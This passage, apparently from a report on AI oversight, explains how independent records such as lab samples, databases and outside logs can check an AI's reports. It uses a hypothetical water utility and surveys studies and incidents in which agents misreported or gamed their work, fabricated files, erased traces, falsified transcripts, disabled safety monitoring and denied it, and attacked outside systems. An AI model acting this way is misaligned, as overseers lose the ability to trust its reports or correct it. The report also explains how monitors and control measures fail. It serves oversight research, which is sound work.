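The false records may also be few and important. Six hours of solvent at one probe accounts for only 360 of the week's two million readings. If the AI falsified only those, 299 checks spread over the whole log would have about a 5% chance of hitting one. But if the auditor draws only from the intake probe's 10,080 readings, 83 checks give a 95% chance. Random checks work best when someone first decides where a lie would matter, as long as the draw stays unpredictable.

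### Estimating the incidents on neither list

An audit of the log cannot count the incidents the log omits, but a second list can help estimate their number. Suppose that over a year the AI lists 80 contamination incidents, the laboratory finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Together they found 90. The AI listed 20 of the laboratory's 30 incidents, or two thirds. If it also listed two thirds of all incidents, the total is 80 divided by two thirds, or 120, and 30 incidents are on neither list.

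This is the capture-recapture method, which ecologists use to count animals by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch is marked. The estimated total is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap, here 80 × 30 / 20 = 120. With lists this short, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 95 to 145.

Researchers also use the method on people's records. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared two registers of work injuries, one with 70,063 cases and the other with 44,075, of which 31,189 were in both. The simple formula gives an estimate of about 16,000 more injuries missing from both registers. The study's own model, which accounts for workers' sex, age and country of birth, gives 13,522. The study also found that the estimated share of injuries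 that went unreported was about 50% higher among workers with precarious jobs than among those with standard jobs.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the two-list estimate:

- The total does not change between one list and the other.
- Every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list.
- Appearing on one list does not affect the chance of appearing on the other.
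- Nobody makes mistakes in matching cases across the lists.

At the utility, the AI can break the assumptions about equal chances and independence. Suppose the laboratory's test detects solvents but not a certain pesticide, and the AI reports most solvent leaks and no pesticide leaks. If there were 120 solvent leaks and 80 pesticide leaks in the year, the lists would still have 80 and 30 entries with 20 in common. The estimate would still be 120, although the true total is 200. Even 800 pesticide leaks would give the same estimate, because incidents that both lists are certain to miss don't change the counts used to calculate it.

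An AI that knew what the laboratory had found could lower the estimate further. If it listed the same 30 incidents, the formula would give 30 × 30 / 30, or 30, and the board would conclude that nothing was missing. An AI that mostly listed incidents the laboratory tends to miss would shrink the overlap and make the estimate too high, but an AI trying to look good has no reason to do that.

Human record-keeping produces the same bias without any intent to deceive. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives the example of cancer registries that compare death certificates with hospital records, both of which are more likely to include severe cases. In Norway, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a doctor may certify a death as work-related because the police and the labour inspectorate already know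 about it. Both kinds of dependence increase the overlap between sources and lower the estimate.

A third list allows some testing for dependence between the other two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason and found only one study that had used three. But a third list that also misses the pesticide would not reveal it.

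A better remedy is for the board to try to make the laboratory's list representative, since it cannot do this for the AI's list. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) notes that unequal chances of being recorded do not bias the estimate if they affect only one of two otherwise independent lists. Suppose the laboratory's methods cover every contaminant and its random sampling catches each incident with the same probability of one quarter. Out of 120 incidents, it finds about 30. Whichever 80 incidents the AI reports, on average 20 of them will also be on the laboratory's list, and the estimate will come out at about 120, so long as the AI does not know which incidents the laboratory caught.

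*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to AI agents with incomplete logs and sets out six conditions for doing so. All its data is synthetic, so it does not show how the method performs when a real agent has a reason to hide its actions.

### Recovering the state of the plant from corrupted sensors

The board might instead try to work out the true state of the water from the sensors it already has, assuming the AI or an intruder has corrupted only some of them. In January 2000, for example, an intruder seized controllers in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, and released a million litres of sewage into a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel.

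Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, cite that case and ask how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate. In their model, the plant's state is a list of numbers, such as pressures and concentrations. A known matrix A turns the state at one moment into the state at the next, and a known matrix C turns the state into sensor readings. An attacker controls up to q sensors and can make them show any values. The overseer knows q but not which sensors the attacker controls.

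They prove that the overseer can always recover the true state if and only if every pair of different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Formally, for every nonzero difference z between two states, more than 2q sensors must have a nonzero entry in at least one of Cz, CAz, CA²z and so on, up to the last reading taken.

A small case shows where the 2q comes from. Suppose clean and contaminated water differ on only four sensors, and the attacker may control two of them. Two sensors show clean water and two show solvent. Either the water is clean and the attacker faked the solvent readings, or it is contaminated and the attacker faked the clean ones. Both explanations fit the data, so no calculation can determine which is true. With five such sensors, at least three are sound, and the board can go with the majority.

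Recovery is therefore possible only if fewer than half the sensors are corrupted, which means at most 2 out of 5, or 99 of the utility's 200. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach this maximum once the overseer has taken enough readings. "Almost all" means that the exceptions would have probability zero if the numbers in A and C were drawn at random. But a water network's matrices are not random, and its pressure gauges do not respond to solvent at all. If only three of the 200 sensors respond to it, the board can tolerate one corrupted sensor, and an AI that controlled two could hide the leak. Readings over time help if the plume drifts past more probes, but the proof shows that they stop helping after as many time steps as there are numbers in the state.

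The model also assumes that the plant behaves linearly, that the overseer knows how it behaves, and that the attacker holds the same sensors throughout. These assumptions are reasonable for an intruder who needs time to break into each device. The utility's AI already holds all 200 sensors, so the theorem offers no guarantee for any method that uses only their readings.

The limit of one half applies when the overseer does not know which sensors are corrupted. An overseer who knows that a particular sensor is sound can rely on that sensor alone. For example, if the county installed and read a single solvent probe itself and reported the reading by telephone, that reading would settle whether there is solvent at that spot, however many of the AI's sensors gave a different result.

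### Ten monitors and one chemist

Several AI models usually provide fewer independent opinions than their number suggests, which matters to a board that might prefer many AI monitors because they are cheap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the judges carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of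 the time.

More accurate models still repeat one another's mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from three companies that were each 91% to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two answers. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and their effective number of independent judges was about 1.4. Mixing six leading models with five weaker ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups shared few errors. But a majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than one of the mixed panel, 93.3% against 91.5%. The effective number measures how much judges repeat one another's mistakes, so a panel of independent but poor judges can score well on it.

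Those models were given questions that had not been doctored, but monitors that read the same doctored source have a further reason to agree. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of AI agents read one shared feed and accepted a rumour more than half the time. Neither a majority vote nor a judge with access to the original material brought the rate below 50%.

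Suppose ten AI monitors at the utility read the AI's database, and each has the same sensitivity (0.6) and false-alarm rate (0.05) as the chemist. This week none of them raises an alarm, but the chemist calls. If the board treats all eleven sources as independent, it multiplies their likelihood ratios and gets a probability of contamination of about 1 in 23,000.

But suppose the board also thinks that, if the water is contaminated, there is an even chance that the database conceals it. Silence from all ten monitors is then only slightly more likely if the water is clean, with a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.84, compared with 0.42 for one independent silent channel. After the chemist's call, the probability of contamination is about 17%, compared with 20% if the board had no monitors. The board would therefore send for another sample, whereas it would have ignored the call if it had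 treated the monitors and the chemist as eleven independent sources.

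## Experiments comparing AI agents' reports with separate records

The calculations about the utility used invented figures. Since late 2025, researchers have measured how often AI agents' reports match a separate record of what happened, such as a database or a log of the files an agent opened. The agents did ordinary office and programming tasks, and nobody told them to deceive.

### Completion claims and the database

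Suppose an airline's AI agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the airline's database shows neither. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this a false success and counts such cases in two public collections of test runs.

The first collection, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. One AI plays the customer, the agent under test uses software tools to change records, and a program compares the final database with the correct result. Agents from eight model families failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In their closing messages, the agents claimed success in 36% of these failures, admitted in 44% that they had not done the job, and were ambiguous in the rest. Advani sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "has been processed", and a check by hand agreed with the sorting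 for 91.5% of the 200 messages checked.

If every agent that succeeded also said so, agents in these tests were about 2.8 times as likely to claim success when they had succeeded as when they had failed (the likelihood ratio), and about 7% of the claims were false. Most of the claims were true mainly because the agents usually succeeded. If agents reported the same way on harder tasks, where they fail more often, many more of their claims would be false.

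In the second collection, AppWorld, agents operate email, payment and shopping apps. When they finish, they record "success" or "fail", and separate tests check the state of the apps. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" every time they finished. Their reports have a likelihood ratio of 1, like the utility's Monday report, so Advani left them out. The other two sometimes recorded "fail", but recorded "success" in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. The models in this collection, such as GPT-4o, are older than those in the first.

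The databases are good checks because an agent can change them only with the tools it uses for the job, so it cannot make a refund appear without issuing one.

Many developers would instead ask another AI to read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested this with five models as judges and several sets of instructions. The judges were scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even with the full specification of the task. On AppWorld, the judges had to tell false successes from admitted failures using only the list of actions, and the best score was 0.54.

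The judges treated confident closing language as a sign that the agent had finished. They consistently rated runs where the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed than runs where it falsely claimed success, although the agent had failed in both. An overseer who used these judges to decide which agents to trust would favour the ones that hid their failures.

A much simpler program did better than the judges. It was trained on runs whose true outcome was known from the separate tests, and it used either word patterns in the messages or sequences of actions. It scored 0.83 on the first collection and 0.95 on the second. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of customer-service runs for human review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of the flagged runs were false alarms, and rewriting agents' admissions in a confident style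 changed the program's verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, so newer models might do better.

False successes made up 45% of failures for the airline and 48% for the shop, but only 3% for the telephone company. In the telephone tests, the simulated customer could check the state of the service, so an agent couldn't easily persuade the customer that a broken phone worked. This fits the idea that independent verification discourages false reports. But Advani treats it as an observation, not as evidence of a cause, because only one of the three settings had this feature, and that setting produced just 15 false successes and differed from the other two in further ways.

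### Planted defects as a challenge test

A database can show whether an agent issued a refund, but not whether it read a document carefully. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied document review with the OverclaimBench test suite. They asked agents to review large sets of files, recorded which files each agent opened, and planted defects for it to find. A planted defect is a challenge test, a known event introduced deliberately to see whether a channel detects it.

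The suite has five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service and vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Twelve models produced 1,140 runs. Each set of files was small enough to fit in every commercial model's working context, and an agent got credit for a file if it saw even one line unique to that file. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs.

Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. In 52.8%, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, although it was instructed to say how it had scoped the review. The share of misleading reviews ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. A program used the transcripts to list the files the agents had seen, and an AI judge compared the agents' claims with that list.

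The 15 planted defects included a fraud alarm whose response someone had disabled and a backup job that reported success while failing. Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues listed every line an agent would need to read to find each defect. They then checked that a model reported the defect when given only the relevant files, because otherwise a miss might only mean that the defect was too hard to find. To guard against guessing, they also checked that the model did not report the defect after they repaired it or removed any necessary file.

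| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. These figures pool different tasks and models, so they don't show that claiming completeness causes misses. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most, but their readers knew that someone still had to look at the remaining files.

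Across all the runs, agents missed about half of the planted defects. Their measured sensitivity was therefore about 0.5, whereas the chemist's 0.6 was an assumption. The measured figure applies to real defects only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones and the agent can't tell the two apart.

Agents sometimes missed a defect even after opening the right file. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the others. In a follow-up with one faulty proof, some agents restated the bad step in its correct form and then certified the proof, saying that they had checked it line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the agents may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the proof as written.

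In 1,200 further tests, an agent was either required or forbidden to share the work with other agents. Sharing raised the proportion of defects found from 49.9% to 69.6% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 in 600 to 195. A larger share of the incomplete reviews were misleading when the work was shared (93.8% compared with 80.7%), but the number that were misleading still fell from 276 to 183.

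These rates should not be applied to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus and chose large, nested sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### Concealed failures and erased traces

Management researchers have long studied how subordinates hide bad news from their superiors. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, looked for the same behaviour in AI agents. They tested 11 models on 200 tasks that could not be completed as instructed, usually because a tool was broken or a file was missing. Because they had caused these failures themselves, they knew what an accurate report would contain.

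| Obstacle | What counted as concealment | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is disabled | Answering without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the information needed | Answering without reporting the gap | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, with a similar one beside it | Answering from the similar file without saying so | 53.6% |
| The agent has no tool for downloading the file | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% |
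| The file to download does not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% |

In the two download tasks, the agent sometimes made up the file, saved it under the requested name and presented it as real. It did this in 22% of runs when the download tool was missing and in 45% when the file did not exist. The invented documents included medical records and policy reports. An overseer who checked the folder to confirm the agent's report would have found a file there.

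Guo and colleagues then told three of the models not to guess and to report any problem, which lowered their concealment rates from 64–83% to 25–50%. Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format lowered rates from 88–95% to 48–73%. The second result may be relevant to the utility, where a weekly report with a box for every reading might encourage the AI to fill in a number for a failed probe.

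Each obstacle had only 40 tasks, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 never concealed the failure when the file did not exist, and Guo and colleagues think this is probably because it was trained against deception. But GPT-5 did not report the failure in 72.5% of the tasks where it had no download tool. Guo and colleagues define deception by comparing the report with what happened, and do not require intent to mislead.

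In an experiment from October 2026, Yang, Lu and colleagues (*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*) gave 15 models a routine data task in a folder containing a file the researchers had planted. The file could run harmless code that nobody had asked for. A monitor outside the agent's environment logged every file that the agent or the code created, changed or deleted, and the agent could not reach this log.

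The unrequested code ran in 62 of 90 trials. In 49 of those, the agent's final report did not mention the security problem. In three more, the agent mentioned the problem but denied that the code had run, although the logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs. The other ten reports mentioned the problem without a false denial. The agents had noted some risk in their working text in 46 of the 62 trials, so not all of the omissions were due to ignorance.

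Inspecting the folder afterwards would not always have shown whether the code had run. The code left a marker file each time it ran, but in ten trials the agent later deleted or overwrote it. In another trial the code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own report where the marker would have been. The outside log distinguished these cases because it recorded events as they happened and the agent could not edit it.

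Each model had only six trials, all with the same agent software, and some agents may have guessed they were being tested. The rates could therefore be quite different in other settings. The finding that reports and final files can both hide what happened does not depend on the exact rates.

### Detecting doctored measurements

In all these experiments, the researchers could compare a report with a reliable record. The Alignment Research Center's example of the guarded diamond concerned a harder case, in which the AI has tampered with the measurements themselves. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built four datasets to test whether a detector could recognise such tampering.

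One dataset consists of short computer programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault meant to hold a diamond. Three measurements check for the diamond: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. Some programs remove the diamond but leave all three measurements indicating that it is there, for example by putting in a hard rock and rewriting the code that reports shine. A detector is trained on simple programs, where the measurements are always right, and complex ones, where they may be wrong. It has to distinguish real diamonds from faked ones, but its training data doesn't show whether the diamond is really present in any complex program.

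One method uses cases where the sensors disagree. If tampering fools two sensors but not the third, the contradiction shows that something odd happened. The method trains a detector to recognise such cases from a model's internal activations, then applies it where all three sensors agree. On the vault programs, this method and three others beat simple baselines, but none matched a detector trained on the true answers. The disagreement method did best on a set of stories about AIs, some of which planned to fool an auditor, though it was still far from perfect. On a third dataset, about whether computer functions that pass their tests are correct, no method came much closer than the baselines to matching a detector trained on the true answers.

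Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the tampering themselves, without training an AI to do it, and they describe the datasets as artificial. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later studied a related problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They tried to flag cases where a model's internal features differed substantially from those seen in training. Their results were also mixed. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that such methods may be useful in low-stakes settings but probably need further advances before use in high-stakes ones.

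### Whether a second AI is an independent check

A second AI helps to the extent that it is right when the first one is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this by giving pairs of models the same true and false claims. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both accept a given false claim is

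p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two monitors at the utility each accept 30% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 9%. Using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found average error correlations of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, both monitors would accept about 17% and 14% of false claims, respectively. Reducing each monitor's acceptance rate to 20% would help more than using different families, since both would then accept about 10% even at the higher correlation.

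In pairs of models from the same family, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% in pairs from different families. With a second method of reading the activations, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families did not help. The 15 models ranged widely in size, but all had openly available weights, and the claims were fixed statements rather than reports from an agent. Even so, a utility should not assume that buying its monitor from a different company makes the monitor independent.

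Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But the method can't detect when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Models that have learned to answer consistently mostly make this kind of error.

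In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, the largest such comparison. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another leaderboard, with more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or of similar size agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

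Some of this dependence would be hard for a buyer to foresee. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote discarded dissenting answers, but an overseer with another way to verify answers could treat dissent as a reason to check.

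People's errors are also correlated, though apparently less than AI models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Kohli found that nine AI judges were worth about two independent votes, and put the corresponding figure for human annotators at between 4.0 and 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in Kohli's main test, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

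These correlations could arise because some questions are hard for everyone or because the answer key is wrong. Kohli tested the first explanation and found that differences in difficulty accounted for only 7% to 14% of the gap in the main test. The second is harder to rule out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of AI judge made correlated errors when grading work against a set of criteria. The results do not show whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading, or conventions that the human graders followed but never wrote down.

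Ignoring the errors that AI judges share can change a decision. Hossain and colleagues used panels of AI judges to compare pairs of AI systems. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system's advantage was statistically significant when the analysis treated the judges as independent, but not when it allowed for shared errors.

### When the audited AI can reply

In those studies, each model gave its verdict without hearing from the others. In practice, an AI auditor might raise an objection and let the audited AI answer it. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog post from May 2026, describes a small test of this arrangement with 150 cases about purchasing, system access and disclosures accompanying new AI models.

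In each case, one AI made a decision and submitted evidence that fell just short of what the rules required. A second AI, the auditor, gave a private first verdict. In most versions of the test, the first AI then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict. In one example, the first AI wanted to certify a model that had met its overall target but performed poorly for some small-business customers. When the auditor objected, the first AI conceded that its evidence was incomplete but argued for certifying the model anyway, with the weakness disclosed.

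When the first AI did not reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. When it did reply, the auditor dropped a correct objection in 12% of cases, although the reply contained no new evidence of a kind the rules allowed. The rate fell to 4% when the experimenter reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence, urgency or a polished explanation in place of evidence. The remaining failures were all in the disclosure cases, especially those where the first AI could read the auditor's full reasoning and address the exact point in doubt.

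This is weak evidence. If the true rate without a reply were also 12%, there would still be about a 4% chance of no wrong approvals in 25 cases. The cases were deliberately borderline, and the post doesn't show how often an auditor would back down on clearer ones. It does describe a plausible way for an auditor to lose its independence while keeping full access to the raw evidence, and compares this with human auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit.

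The post considers a rule that would let an auditor withdraw an objection only after receiving new evidence or explaining why the requirement no longer applied. It also notes that the rule could block justified withdrawals, since a new argument about old evidence is sometimes correct.

### People who disregarded an independent reading

Human overseers can also defer to a machine even when they have better evidence in front of them. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other information. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss an event because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the aid's wrong advice.

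Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. Half had gauges and a computer aid, and half had only the gauges. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were 100% reliable, and told those with the aid that it was very reliable but could be wrong. The students with the aid did worse at monitoring the flight. They missed events when the aid gave no prompt, and they followed its advice even when the gauges and their training contradicted it.

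An aid can still be useful. *Automation*, an account of related research, reports that people with an aid responded correctly to 88.67% of events, and people without one to 83.68%. But the aid alone was right about 88% of the time, so people who combined it with other information did about as well as the aid did by itself. If the utility's chair behaved the same way, the chemist's calls would add almost nothing to the AI's weekly report, however reliable the laboratory was.

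Wrong suggestions from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. Some people stop checking the other information, some check it and explain it away, and some look at it without taking it in. Sending the chair more laboratory results would not necessarily help with any of these failures.

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied how accountable professional pilots were for their performance during simulated flights and found no significant difference between the groups. Regardless of group, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since more careful pilots may also be more inclined to feel accountable.

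Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions afterwards were also likely to "remember" indicators they had expected to see but that had not been there. A chair who approved the AI's report might therefore sincerely recall that the laboratory had confirmed it, even if the chemist had never called.

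## What outside records revealed about deployed AI systems

In the experiments, researchers knew what an accurate report would contain because they had planted the defect, broken the tool or kept the log themselves. Ordinary work isn't set up this way, so when a deployed AI misreports what it did, people find out only if another record survives and someone compares the report with it.

### Programmers who contradicted their coding agents

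Programmers who use AI coding agents routinely compare what an agent reports with what the software does. An agent says a new feature works, the programmer tries it, and it fails. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects whose developers had made their logs public. They looked for misalignment, defined as breakdowns that become visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. An AI model flagged possible episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them for lack of evidence in the conversation. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of those to be genuine.

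In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming too early that it had succeeded or finished. That comes to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained a detected case. Both figures include a false claim only if the developer noticed it and objected in the chat, so neither is the rate at which agents misreport. Developers who believed the agent, or who fixed the problem without commenting, left no trace in the log. The databases in Advani's benchmark tests, by contrast, exposed false claims whether or not anyone complained.

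Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in only 3% and after an objection in 91%. In about half of the misreporting episodes, the log did not show why the agent had gone wrong.

Misalignment became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of it. Part of that growth may reflect a shift towards command-line agents, which work with less supervision and had a higher share of misreporting (27%) than agents inside a code editor (20%). The growth was not statistically significant within either group.

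### Disabled monitors and a stranger's software project

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled safety monitoring during routine coding work. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026), a staff member had told one agent not to send messages about its task. The agent also disabled automatic safety alerts, apparently because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. The other agent removed the monitoring from a program it was migrating. When researchers asked, it denied removing the monitoring, but OpenAI had evidence that it had.

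OpenAI does not yet have what it calls a "satisfying explanation". It is investigating whether the agents were just too persistent in their tasks or specifically tend to evade monitoring. It has also told an automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. Work done after an agent removes a monitor is harder to reconstruct, because a lack of alerts is no longer evidence that nothing went wrong. Outsiders know about these two cases because OpenAI, which held the evidence, chose to publish an account.

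In a July 2026 test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 ran with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. This left some of the evidence with someone outside the test. AISI described the incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and reported that no harm resulted.

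The maintainer had received the code directly, so this evidence did not depend on reports from the model or AISI. But a project's records would not show who was behind a set of fake accounts, whereas AISI could examine the model. AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked no less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful, so its answers were a poor guide to its conduct. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, which leaves some doubt about how they would behave outside tests.

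### The transcripts OpenAI supplied first

Also in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI experiment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in which perhaps a third of the tasks were impossible as set. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they exchanged messages on an improvised board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that before an outside review, people believed one or two agents had carried out the attack.

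The figure of 700 comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI held the records behind these findings. METR could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. During the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. This is a sensible way to find examples of an attack, but it cannot show how much the search missed.

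METR compared the transcripts with a second record, the messages on the board. It drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could find the writer of only three. Because the sample was so small, the transcripts might have covered anywhere from about 7% to 45% of the attack messages. OpenAI searched more closely and found the writers of six of the fifteen. It then checked about 300 attack messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts actually covered about 30%.

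METR had asked for broader data before the second visit. OpenAI kept to the existing set because assembling the rest would take a lot of time, and METR agreed on condition that it could describe the gap. After OpenAI's own check confirmed that most of the activity was missing, it invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. A simple search had selected every transcript that mentioned the main board.

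METR then drew another 100 messages. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the likely source of six more. It concluded that the agents in the larger set accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board, although a little of what those agents did was missing because of system resets and truncated transcripts.

With the broader set, METR also learned during its third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained such entries. The falsifications METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Even so, a transcript is not a fully independent channel if the agent can falsify its entries.

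METR's check could measure only how well the transcripts covered activity on the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would have written no messages to sample, and the final search would have missed it too. The first transcripts could still include such an agent, because OpenAI had selected them by signs other than use of the board.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the agents' earlier use of such boards during training and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face gave outside support for the end date by reporting that it had cut off the agents' access on July 13, and the transcripts are consistent with this. The integrity of the board's records is less certain, because by the time OpenAI copied them on July 20, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held them. METR thinks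 it unlikely that agents altered the records significantly but could not rule it out.

### An investigation that relied on the same AI

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days. METR delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on that model.

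The analysis agents made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time, including overlooking a large amount of data for a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, one of the studied agents submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the case did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

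METR did not catch its analysis agents lying, but was not confident that it would have caught them if they had. The team thought human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. People could check passages against the original transcripts, but the analysis agents usually chose which passages they saw.

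The transcripts also offer little evidence that some AI agents will report others. METR's scan found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead.

### An estimate just below two

Developers also report on themselves. In August 2026, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

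METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could not tell whether that estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. The utility's weekly average misled the board in a similar way.

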